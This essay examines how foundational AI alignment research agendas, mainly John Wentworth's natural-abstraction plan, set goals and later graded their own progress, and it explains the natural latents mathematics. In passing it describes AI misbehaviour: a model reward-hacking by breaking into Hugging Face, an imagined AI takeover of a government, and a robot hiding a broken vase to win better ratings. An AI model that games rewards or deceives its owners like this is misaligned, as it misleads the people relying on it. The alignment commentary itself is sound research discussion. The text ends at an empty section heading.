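# How foundational AI alignment agendas set their own goals and graded themselves after 2019

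## What a research agenda promises and how its authors can grade it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Most of them train a language model, look at how it behaves, and train it again. The consultancy Arb Research guessed in its 2025 survey of technical AI safety that more than 500 people do this work full-time. A smaller group of researchers suspects that fixing models after the fact will stop working once AI systems become far more capable than people, and that the field needs a theory first.

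Both groups organise their work into agendas. An agenda is a multi-year research programme with a stated problem, a method, and a reason to think the method would help align AI (known in the field as a "theory of change"). The borders between agendas are loose. Arb Research covered about 70 of them and said that what holds one together may be a shared method, a shared aim, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". It called the everyday retraining work at AI companies "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Work can only be graded against its goals if someone has set them, so the agendas that can be graded this way are mostly those where a named person or a small group wrote down what they were after.

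An agenda is foundational when it aims at a general theory of agents, concepts, explanations or guarantees rather than at fixing a particular model. The best-known strand is called agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on it, told the interviewer Will Petillo that it asks what it means, mathematically, for an algorithm to be an agent, which types of agent are possible, and what each type can do. She uses "agent" for any system that has goals, learns a model of the world and plans with it, so the theory has to cover humans as well as machines. The case for starting early predates the work discussed below. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in the mid-2010s that designing an aligned smarter-than-human system has theoretical prerequisites beyond those for designing a misaligned one. If they were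 right, researchers who wait for such systems to arrive before working on the theory will start too late.

Six programmes have set themselves goals of this kind in public and later reported on them:

- John Wentworth, an independent researcher, published *The Plan* in 2021 and has updated it every year since, with a theory of natural abstractions (summaries of a system that many different minds would arrive at because of how the system itself works) at its centre.
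- Vanessa Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), with the aim of building a mathematical theory of intelligent agents out of the theory of machine learning.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 and came back to lead in 2026, looks for formal explanations of why neural networks behave as they do.
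- Steven Byrnes, who laid out his programme of brain-like AGI safety in a 2022 series of posts, studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts in case future artificial general intelligence (AGI) learns the way a brain does.
- Quintin Pope and Alex Turner launched shard theory in 2022, on the idea that training by reward builds up many separate, context-dependent influences on behaviour ("shards"), in people and perhaps in AI.
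- The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to develop AI whose outputs come with quantitative guarantees of safety.

### Why nobody can just run a benchmark

In most of machine learning, researchers grade their work with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, and anyone with the model can run it. Foundational alignment work has no ready equivalent.

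A research agenda can be hard to grade partly because the systems it is meant for may not exist yet. Kosoy told Petillo that the danger she works on is "not really an existing problem", since no AI at the time could model the world well enough to cause such a large catastrophe. She also doubted that measurements on current models would carry over to future ones. A trend fitted to current systems may stop holding as systems advance, or developers may switch to different algorithms to which it doesn't apply.

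Not every foundational researcher still accepts this. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano saw no conceptually surprising step between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to earn reward and a model that would try to take over the US government. On that view, the dangerous system is a scaled-up version of the present one, and researchers can test a theory of present networks on those networks. Such tests would still not show whether the theory helps. Christiano presents ARC as a backup plan in case existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he gives a 20 to 30 percent chance. Researchers would find out whether the backup works only if those methods did break down, which would be rather late.

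Wentworth argued in *The Plan* that proxy measures of alignment will not do, even for now. Researchers can invent them easily, he wrote, but improving on them need not bring anyone closer to the goal, just as extending the range of gliders does not get anyone to the moon. More practical researchers share this worry but draw a different conclusion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind paper, sets out an agenda for training agents on human feedback. It lists five sources of evidence for whether an agent is aligned: design choices, testing, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. Testing and interpretability are available today. Researchers disagree about how much a good result on today's model should reassure anyone about a much stronger one.

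Wentworth wants to test his theory against evidence from a wider range of systems. He complained that nobody trying to understand how an *E. coli* bacterium makes decisions would choose the proof-based decision theories that MIRI had studied, which he took as a sign that MIRI's questions were too narrow. A general theory of agents should yield correct claims about bacteria, cats and markets, which researchers can observe. Such observations are only a partial check, because a theory could fit bacteria well and still be of no practical use to an AI developer.

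Mathematicians can check a proof whether or not the systems it describes exist, but they check only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy illustrated this limit with an example from computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not help someone who uses their birthday as a password. The same limit applies in her own field. Learning theorists have proved that certain algorithms learn to act almost as well as possible, with a feasible amount of computation, in certain environments. Those proofs assume an environment with no irreversible steps, but in the real world, as Kosoy noted, people can walk off cliffs. Anyone who grades an agenda by counting theorems will count these, even though they give no guarantee to a developer whose AI could make a permanent mistake.

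Kosoy defends proof on the grounds that a researcher who has one needs to become confident only in a list of stated assumptions. She thinks this is far better than trusting a chain of rules of thumb that may each hide an assumption. That seems right, and it suggests that a grader should look at how closely the assumptions match the world and whether the match is improving.

### Four kinds of statement

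Without an existing benchmark to use, researchers have to write their own tests. They do this in several kinds of statement, which look alike but need to be treated differently later. An invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose that in 2022 a researcher called Marta starts an agenda she names goal-reading. She worries that an AI might pursue a goal its makers don't know about, so she wants a mathematical definition of "having a goal" and a procedure that applies the definition to a neural network and outputs the network's goal.

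A **success criterion** is a statement of what would count as the agenda working, made before the result is known. For example, Marta writes, "Other people will train ten networks, each with a goal they keep secret from me. The agenda has worked if my procedure names at least nine of them."

She also sets a **milestone**, a specific intermediate result that may or may not have a date: "By the end of 2023 I will prove that the definition gives the right answer for a thermostat." She could reach it on time and still be far from her goal for the ten networks. How much credit it deserves depends on whether the thermostat proof is a step toward handling networks, which she doesn't know.

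A **desideratum** is a property that a theory, algorithm or estimator must have before its authors will accept it. Marta's reads, "The definition must give the same answer whichever programming language the system runs in." Desiderata help rule out bad candidates, but meeting them is poor evidence that the job is done. For example, a definition under which nothing ever has a goal would meet Marta's requirement. Kosoy made much the same point about safety to Petillo. If the only requirement were that an AI not be dangerous, an algorithm that does nothing would meet it. A list of desiderata therefore needs at least one item that a useless answer would fail.

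A **forecast** is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability. Suppose Marta gives her procedure a 30 percent chance of passing the secret-goal test by 2027. If the procedure fails, her agenda has failed its criterion, but that is little reason to fault her forecast, because she said failure was more likely than success. A single forecast reveals little about her calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen), and judging it fairly would take many forecasts. Christiano separated goals from forecasts in *Returning to ARC*. He described ARC's most ambitious goals, which include finding explanations of trained models automatically and using them to answer questions that sampling the model could not feasibly settle. He then gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving these goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's labour obsolete.

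Actual statements are often harder to classify. In 2021, Wentworth wrote "expect/hope" about having efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. This is a milestone with a date, but it is hardly a forecast if he meant "hope" rather than "expect". How harshly a reader should judge him if he misses the date depends on which word the reader goes by.

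In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth called his plan a "median happy trajectory" and added that he was not really optimizing to make it happen. He was working on obstacles that stand in the way of many possible plans. This is a reasonable way to do research under uncertainty, but it means critics should grade him on his progress on those obstacles rather than on the steps of the plan, which he wasn't trying to carry out.

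### Four kinds of grade

A self-grade is the authors' later statement of how far they met a criterion or milestone. Self-grades also come in several forms, some of which hardly look like grades.

In a **status report**, the researcher describes where each problem stands. Marta would write that she has the thermostat theorem, that simple robots in mazes are still an open problem, and that she has no idea yet how to treat a neural network. A reader learns a lot about goal-reading from this, but has to look up the old milestones to find out whether she is late, because she doesn't have to mention them in a status report.

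In a **yearly review**, Marta compares what she did that year with what she had planned the December before: "I meant to finish the maze proof and spent eight months repairing the thermostat one." She does this every December, whether or not the year went well. The fixed date is useful mainly because people can notice when a review is missing. But if she compares each year only with the plan just before it, later reviews won't cover a 2022 aim that she quietly left out of the 2023 plan.

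Marta writes a **retrospective** when the work, or a phase of it, is over. Looking back in 2026, she concludes that her definition assumed one goal per system, that trained networks seem to have several, and that she could have found this out in the first month. Nobody is better placed to identify which assumption caused the failure, but she can easily remember her original aim as more modest than it was. Researchers who drift away from an abandoned agenda may also never write a retrospective, and those still raising money for their agenda have reasons to judge it gently.

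Last, she may publish an **announced change of direction**: "We no longer try to read goals. We now predict what a network will do in unfamiliar situations, which is a sharper problem." She doesn't grade her earlier work, but by calling the new problem sharper, she concedes that the old one was less well defined. She leaves unclear whether she dropped the old problem because she couldn't solve it or because she had found a better one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this sort of announcement in *Competing with sampling* (2025), which introduced the goal of beating random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as more concrete than ARC's previous ones and more directly tied to useful applications. This openly compares the goals but doesn't show how far ARC had got with the previous ones.

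### Four questions for any self-grade

1. Did the authors write the criterion before they did the work?
2. Did they grade the result on the original wording?
3. Did they say what would count as failure?
4. Could an outsider apply the test?

If Marta decides only after proving her thermostat theorem that thermostats were the main test all along, she is certain to pass. Dated public posts make this easy to catch. Foundational researchers do have an excuse for not fixing their criteria early. As Wentworth explained in *The Plan*, researchers are so confused about agency that they don't yet know which questions matter most. He expected the field to need about five years to develop a general roadmap and a set of tools. A criterion chosen while researchers are still confused may well test for the wrong thing. The excuse is weaker for milestones, since even a confused researcher can say what she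 hopes to prove by next spring.

The wording of a goal can change for good or bad reasons, and some change is expected as results come in. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained that the agenda had developed so much over about 15 months that the two most recent public accounts left out much of what ARC now considers central. But if Marta's "nine of ten networks" becomes "nine of ten networks to which the definition applies", she can pass a test she would have failed, and she may not notice. She can avoid this by grading her work against the old wording first and then explaining the new wording, which takes only a paragraph. If the old text is still public, readers can make the comparison themselves. A commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025), for example, quoted passages from the 2023 and 2024 versions to Wentworth and judged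 the new version against them.

Marta's criterion settles what happens at nine networks out of ten but not at six. She could have added that she would give up the definition below five. Christiano comes close to such a commitment when he calls ARC's work a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and says that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability it will find out within six to twelve months. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, by contrast, Kosoy describes starting from plausible assumptions, trying to build a theory, and counting its richness, fit with other knowledge, explanatory power and practical use as evidence that she is on the right track. If no such theory results, she writes, "we probably also learned something". She was defending one particular assumption about rational agents. Her remark is hard to fault as a description of how science works, but as a test for a whole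 agenda it would give her no point at which to stop.

The secret-goal test is valuable because strangers run it. If Marta had written "I will be less confused about goals", only she could have judged whether she was. Wentworth admitted in 2021 that he did not expect the path he was working towards to be "legibly plausible to other people right now". That may be unavoidable early on, but until it changes, his readers have to take his word for it. Even a public, precise test needs someone who knows the mathematics and has weeks to run it. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its survey, described its reviewers as non-specialists in almost all of the work, and found technical critiques of agendas "somewhat rare". For many agendas, the most detailed grade is probably the authors' own.

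## John Wentworth's yearly plans from 2021 to 2025

Between September 2021 and the end of 2025, John Wentworth published five reports on his own progress. A reader of the 2022 version of *The Plan* commented that such annual reflections had been "sorely lacking". Wentworth stayed on the same subject throughout, so readers can follow what happened to one early goal, a program that takes a detailed simulation of a physical system and outputs the natural abstractions in it.

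### The six-month test, 2021

Wentworth's standard example of a natural abstraction is a box of gas. The molecules collide constantly, and every collision magnifies any error in what an observer knows about their speeds. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help predict what the gas will do. A superintelligent AI or an alien would end up with the same three numbers as a human physicist, because the collisions destroy the rest of the information.

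In April 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposed that most of the world works like this. He split the idea into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary holds everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- These summaries are the concepts people use every day, such as "tree" or "car".
- Many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.

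To test the first two claims, he planned to run realistic simulations, compute which information matters at a distance, and check whether that information was compact and whether people would recognise it. To test the third, he would train an AI in a simulated environment whose abstractions he already knew, then look for them inside the AI. He hoped to produce a "thermometer" for abstractions that he could use on the real world. He planned to spend at least six months on the project, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

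One reader later asked what would count as success or failure in this test. Wentworth had named the experiments but hadn't said how short a summary had to be or how many of the program's outputs people had to recognise.

Wentworth never got far enough for this to matter. All the experiments needed an algorithm for computing abstractions, and the obvious method was too slow to use. For example, a complete table of how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on the patches in another part would grow exponentially with the number of patches. He had a program that worked for linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, and he hoped to extend it by treating more complicated systems as roughly linear within small regions.

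In his September report on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth called this approach "a nonstarter" because of chaos, which causes most of the information loss in examples like the gas. A chaotic system moves far from its starting point and then returns close to it. Someone who looks only at a small region around that point can't see this movement, so they can't work out which information it destroys.

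He did prove a result that excited him, the Telephone Theorem, named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. He showed that over a long enough line, information either survives perfectly or disappears completely. It survives only in quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of the system, as the energy of the gas is the same from one moment to the next. This helps with the algorithm because finding such quantities means solving equations, which is much easier than the brute-force calculation. He had found the key condition early on, dismissed it as a dead end, and returned to it two and a half months later. In between, he spent a couple of months extending an older theorem in statistics, and he still wasn't sure how to apply the extended version.

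This is a good self-grade in most respects. Wentworth restated the original claims and experiments, said which approach had failed, and explained why. He hadn't run the experiments, but he ended by writing that he felt "very close to the first big milestone", the program that outputs a system's abstractions.

### The Plan and its first grade, 2021 to 2022

In December 2021, Wentworth published *The Plan*. The first step was to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency". The second was ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. The third step was an ellipsis and the fourth was "profit!", a joke about business plans that leave out a crucial step. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working before AGI killed everyone.

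Abstraction came first on his roadmap because many other questions depend on it. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a neural network contains an agent needs a principled way to decide which parts of the network make up one thing. He expected or hoped to demonstrate algorithms for extracting abstractions in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability while he studied why evolved and trained systems so often divide into modules.

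In the 2022 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He had also tried to calculate a more limited, "local" kind of abstraction in an image-generating network, and reported that this "worked quite well".

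Two years later, he told a commenter what he had meant by "quite well". The network was a small one trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. He had counted it as success if he could move anything in the image in any natural way, a low standard that readers in 2022 couldn't have known about. He got about the same degree of success in a later project but called that one a failure, because by then he wanted to do things like move one person's head.

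Despite the missed milestone, Wentworth's overall grade for the year was "Pretty well!" He measured his progress against an estimate he hadn't published in 2021, that the plan would take about eight years, three for the core theory and five for getting it to work in practice. He judged that he was on schedule or slightly ahead, with seven years left. The only published goal whose deadline had passed was the one he missed.

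Wentworth said yes to nearly every conference and workshop in the first half of 2022, which he called a mistake, and spent a lot of time training new researchers. Theoretical work had gone considerably faster than he expected and practical work mildly slower. He noted that this combination can be a warning that a theory is losing touch with reality, but said the gap was still too small to worry him much.

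He also changed his target. He had ignored corrigibility, an AI's property of letting people correct it or shut it down, because he doubted the concept was coherent. A conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI changed Wentworth's mind. As Wentworth understood the argument, people want their AI to be correctable, so anyone who hopes to express human values in mathematics will have to express corrigibility too. Ambitious value learning remained his long-term target, but he now left the target for early superhuman AI open. He thought researchers should find out which targets can be expressed naturally in an AI's internal concepts, and choose from those.

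Wentworth wrote that his daily work didn't change, because all of these targets still required understanding abstraction. The next step was to implement the algorithms implied by a new proof about the mathematical form of abstractions (the "maxent" form). He also estimated a 40 percent chance that the alignment field would converge, within one to two years, on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

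### The plan in four steps, 2023

Wentworth explained the plan again from the beginning in the 2023 version of *The Plan*. By then it had no missing middle:

1. **Resolve the confusions about agency and abstraction.** Ideally, this would end in what he called a "grand theorem", showing that certain structures inside any trained or evolved system tend to match natural abstractions in its environment.
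2. **Use the theory for interpretability that keeps working on new systems.** Researchers often pick a convenient part of a network, such as a single neuron, and ask what it represents. Many parts turn out to represent several unrelated things at once. Wentworth takes this as a sign that the researchers chose the wrong parts, and the theorem would tell them which ones to look at.
3. **Look through the AI's concepts for a good alignment target.** The AI might already have a concept close to "what these people want", or one close to corrigibility.
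4. **Retarget the search.** If the AI has a general procedure that takes in a goal and searches for a plan, researchers can write the chosen concept into the place where the goal goes.

Suppose a company trains a household robot on its owners' ratings, and the robot learns to search for plans that get high ratings. It might then hide a broken vase because hiding it gets a better rating than admitting to it. Under Wentworth's plan, the company would find the robot's concept of what its owner wants, find where its planning procedure holds the goal of "high ratings", and replace that goal with the concept. The robot would keep everything it knew about vases and owners.

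The fourth step requires the robot to have such a slot. Wentworth acknowledged that general-purpose search might not appear in all capable systems, but argued that much better interpretability would still be valuable without it. A commenter on the 2025 version of *The Plan* thought the step made no sense, because a mind's values are spread messily through it and no small edit could replace them. Another disagreed, arguing that people can easily work out what they would do with quite different goals, which suggests that the ability to plan is separate from the goals it serves.

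The first commenter replied that this might hold for ten minutes. They asked readers to imagine a person who will spend fifty years alone on an island, and whose mind has been edited to make them work on one hard mathematical problem for much of that time. Eventually the person will ask why they are doing it, and an edit that stopped them from asking would probably also damage the curiosity they need to solve the problem. The commenter spent a few hours looking for a way around this and didn't find one, but became somewhat more optimistic that one might exist. The example shows that redirecting a single line of thought is much easier than redirecting a life, and Wentworth's plan requires something closer to redirecting a life. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how an advanced AI would store its goals.

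Another commenter raised a problem with the third step, arguing that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones. If so, an AI could share people's concepts of trees and cars while lacking the ones that matter most for alignment. The gas example doesn't address this objection, because nothing in it depends on the observer.

In the 2023 account of the year's progress, Wentworth led with natural latents, a new mathematical framework that handled approximation and, unlike his earlier theory, didn't need infinite systems. He didn't mention the maxent algorithms he had named as the immediate next step a year before. He may well have dropped them for a better idea, but he never graded that step.

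### A product that users could test, 2023 to 2024

By this time Wentworth wanted a new way to measure progress. He and his collaborator David Lorell explained their work in a dialogue with Oliver Habryka, *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* (2023), while Habryka was assessing Wentworth's application for another Long-Term Future Fund grant. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to build products because these might give them more useful feedback than comments on their technical work. At the end of the year, Wentworth wrote that they had been experimenting for a couple of months with Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, and would probably turn this work into "a simple product" if it went well.

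The image editor was a much better measure of progress than Wentworth's earlier ones, because anyone can tell whether it does what they ask. In 2022 he had judged his progress by gut feeling.

The planned product was an editor that would change natural latents inside an image generator. If the latents matched human concepts, users could alter a person or an object directly, and the rest of the picture would adjust sensibly. Wentworth and Lorell tried to build it quickly by doing the easiest and crudest thing at each step. They thought this probably wouldn't work, but expected to learn something useful if it failed.

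After three to four months, the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little from it. At the end of 2024, Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake. They had also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, hoping to build a simulator that would make existing ones obsolete, but nothing notable had come of that yet. By then they were working on another project with an image generator.

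This was the harshest of his yearly grades. That year he also largely gave up hope that the alignment field would soon settle on shared questions and methods, a hope behind much of his earlier optimism. He now put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%", down from better than even in 2021. He and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves, and they estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track.

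He still thought this was less dire than it sounded. He wrote that the two of them had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. That may be true, but he had never published what he expected in 2020, so readers couldn't check this encouraging comparison any more than they could check the one he made in 2022.

In the 2025 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth didn't mention the editor, the fluid simulator, the second image project or any other product. None of his yearly posts reports a product that reached users.

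### The search for the next foothold, 2025

Wentworth wrote that the main focus had shifted to finding the next "foothold". Natural latents had been the first, and he thought one could reasonably argue that they were the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the core problem. He expected that he and Lorell could probably make a little more progress with them. They did not know what the next foothold would look like, and he described the search as "wide open, very exploratory".

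To show where things stood, he sorted the work into two approaches. In the first, researchers study physical systems and ask which abstractions suit them, as with the gas. He counted the Telephone Theorem and natural latents as largely settled here, along with some methods for dividing a system into parts (an electronic circuit into wires and transistors, for example) and for grouping similar things together. He then listed what was still missing:

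- **Diagrams.** Engineers and scientists draw almost everything as boxes joined by lines. Wentworth wants to know whether this format can express any natural abstraction, and to prove it if so.
- **Representation.** Natural latents help to determine which information a summary must contain, but say much less about what form it should take.
- **Laws.** The theory may pick out pressure and temperature as the variables that matter in a gas, but it doesn't supply the gas law that connects them.
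- **Filling in the details.** Given a summary of a system, nobody has a good general way to generate a realistic small piece of it.

In the second approach, researchers train neural networks on real-world data and look inside them for recurring patterns. If they knew how networks store the structure of their environment, they could read natural abstractions off the networks without first knowing what to look for. Wentworth said he understood this side less well. He thought some existing tools were relevant, including singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. But none of them explained how the structure of the environment ends up in the network, which was the central question.

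A commenter questioned one of the tools, singular learning theory, which Wentworth wrote gives "the right mental picture" of learning. The commenter replied that the basic version describes a learner that can consider every possible solution at once, whereas real training moves through nearby solutions in small steps. A network may therefore never find a solution that can't be built up gradually, however good that solution is.

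The lists make the 2025 post the most informative of the series about the state of the theory. They also show that the original goal was still far off. In September 2021, Wentworth felt very close to having a program that outputs the natural abstractions in a simulated system, but four years later he was still asking what form those abstractions should take.

A commenter on the 2025 version of *The Plan* made a similar complaint. They quoted Wentworth's estimate that he and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive, and wrote that he did not seem to be making much progress relative to how close he said he was. They thought he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory that was "overly simplistic and probably basically useless", and that he would do better to study particular words and concepts in detail and generalise slowly. A second reader agreed, comparing the search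 for a formula for good concepts to a search for a formula for a strong economy.

The first commenter admitted to not having followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024, so their verdict on the mathematics deserves limited weight. They also ranked Wentworth third among all thinkers on the general philosophy of alignment, so simple hostility is unlikely to explain their criticism. Their complaint about pace can be judged without the mathematics. Wentworth had said he needed a large increase in productivity, and a year later he didn't say whether he had achieved it. The replies discussed how many people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, and whether anyone could redirect a mind's search, but none addressed the complaint about pace.

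### Can a median plan fail?

Wentworth calls his plan only a median among many possible ones. He explained why in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), with the example of an engineer in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials. The engineer can't know which design will work, but can make sure they can build prototypes quickly and look for ways to see the electric fields inside a material. Both would help with almost any design, and would probably have led the engineer to the obstacles that mattered in practice, such as impurities in the silicon.

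Wentworth uses the term "robust bottleneck" for a problem that blocks every plan he can think of. Such a problem probably also blocks plans he hasn't thought of, including whichever one the world ends up following.

Even if departing from the four steps doesn't count against Wentworth, two claims could still turn out false: that understanding abstraction is a bottleneck for most plans, and that he is making progress on it.

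The first would be false if developers managed to align very capable AI without any such theory, but this would become clear only at the end. Wentworth did point to some earlier evidence. When he changed his alignment target in 2022, he concluded that abstraction was still the bottleneck, as he would have predicted. But he made that judgment himself, so this isn't much of a test.

The second claim is easier to check, and the record is mixed. Natural latents are a real advance on the theory he had in 2021. On the practical side, he missed the 2022 milestone and the image editor failed. He treated the editor as a badly chosen project and not as evidence against the theory, which is reasonable given how crude the attempt was. But it means the project could have supported the theory and could hardly have counted against it. He could have avoided this by writing down in advance what a fair attempt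 would look like and what he would conclude if it failed.

In 2021, and again in 2023, Wentworth wrote that he would not shift strategy much until AGI was 18 to 24 months away. He would then put something together from whatever he understood. In the 2025 version of *The Plan*, he said only that he and Lorell mostly planned to keep working on the foundations "until very late in the game".

Wentworth's 2025 list of unsolved problems may be the best test of his progress that he has given his readers. A mathematically trained outsider could check whether he has since found a general way to derive a system's laws, or to fill in its details from a summary, but he didn't set a date for solving any of the problems.

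## What the natural latents results achieved, and what outside reviewers said

Natural latents, which Wentworth counts as his first foothold, address when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. Two minds can make the same predictions using different concepts, so anyone who hopes to find a human concept inside an AI wants to know when the AI's model must contain a match. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved that two conditions guarantee a match and that no weaker conditions do.

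### The two conditions

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, without observing the variable directly. The bias of a coin is one example. Take two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over them if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
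- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so there are functions with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in two well-separated chunks of the gas, and once an observer has that reading, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other.

Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mediation error is the information the parts still carry about each other once the latent is known, $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part, $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ or $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$.

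Their main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. In the exact case, suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, so an observer can read $\Lambda'$ off either part. The parts are independent given $\Lambda$, so the two readings of $\Lambda'$ are independent too. But the readings are always equal, and equal quantities can be independent only if they are constant. $\Lambda'$ is therefore constant once $\Lambda$ is known. In the approximate case, the remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

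To apply the theorem to translation, suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, and each has a latent that mediates between those parts. If Alice's latent is also redundant, the theorem implies that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediating latent he has.

The proof of the converse uses the fact that Bob may choose either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's guarantee therefore covers every possible Bob only if her latent satisfies the redundancy condition, meaning that $X_1$ alone determines it and so does $X_2$ alone.

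The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts and on what to expect from those parts. It also assumes that a natural latent exists, and for many pairs of parts none does, even approximately. For example, two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent, because neither flip alone gives much information about the bias.

### A coin flipped two thousand times

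The result changes with more flips. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

If the coin is close to fair, each batch gives its bias to within about 0.016 (one standard deviation), so the two batches nearly always have the same winner unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That band covers 6 percent of the possible biases, and inside it the second batch leaves roughly one bit of doubt about which side won the first. This suggests an average of about 0.06 bits of doubt, and the full calculation gives 0.058.

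The bias mediates with no error, because flips of a coin with a known bias are independent. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the winner of the first batch to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful proof halves this bound.

The example also shows that meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Both batches reveal the winner, but the winner doesn't mediate. Someone who knows only that heads won can't tell whether the coin lands heads 60 or 90 percent of the time, so either batch would help them predict the other. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but no batch reveals it exactly. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth is a compromise. The batches usually agree on the tenth, except when the bias is near a boundary such as 0.35, and someone who knows the tenth learns much less about one batch from the other.

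### What came before

Wentworth's earlier theory couldn't have produced a number like 0.12 bits. The proof of his Telephone Theorem relies on the fact that the information a message carries about the start of the line can never rise from one player to the next or fall below zero, so it must level off. But the theorem describes only the limit of an infinitely long line, so it puts no bound on how much information survives after any finite number of messages.

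In the 2025 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth combined the two results. Information that travels a long way must be copied in many places, which is the redundancy condition. If a variable made of such information also mediates between distant parts, it contains all the information that travels between them.

### Two bounties and a proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell started with a weaker definition of redundancy than the one above. Their original "stochastic" version required only that, once an observer has seen one part, the other part gives no further information about the latent. The observer could still be quite unsure of the latent's value.

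A reader offered an example that the researchers accepted. Suppose a room's temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. An observer who has looked at the mirror may learn nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, and still not know the temperature. The strict or "deterministic" version would replace the temperature with something like "cold enough to fog the mirror". Another reader pointed out that this works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

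The strict version gives much cleaner theorems, but it might miss concepts that the looser version covered. In the March 2025 draft of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of another's, which required extra assumptions about how the two sets of latents relate. In the September version, they asked when one agent's latents are a function of the other's.

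In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. Four months later, they claimed the bounty themselves with their own proof. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), they described the problem as a severe bottleneck and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

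In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) reported a fatal flaw in one step of the proof. They found it after about 20 hours of working through the proof to practice the methods and improve the bound. With Lorell's help, they showed that the error in that step could grow without limit. They still believed the conjecture. In extensive numerical searches over small cases, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

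Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Another researcher, who had independently written down his own version of the conjecture, confirmed that it also proves that version. Under the theorem, the deterministic error is at most a constant times the stochastic error. Contributors lowered that constant from 1,771 to 96, and one of them showed that it can't be below 1.948.

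A constant of 96 is too large to be very useful in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.1 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 9.6 bits, far more than the one bit a yes-or-no concept can hold. If the true constant is close to 2, as the searches suggest, the bound would be 0.2 bits. The theorems in the September paper have separate proofs and never depended on this result. But for a year, the failed proof left no assurance that the strict definition covers enough of the world.

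The second bounty, from May 2025, was for a proof that any two parts have a "maximal" redundant variable. Such a variable would contain everything any other redundant variable does, with an error only a small multiple larger. Grisha Pochuev replied with a counterexample in which the first part is a long random string of bits and the second is a copy that is very occasionally blank. Each bit is redundant with a tiny error, but a variable that holds all of them has an error that grows with the length of the string, so no fixed multiple is enough.

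### What two reviews objected to in 2023

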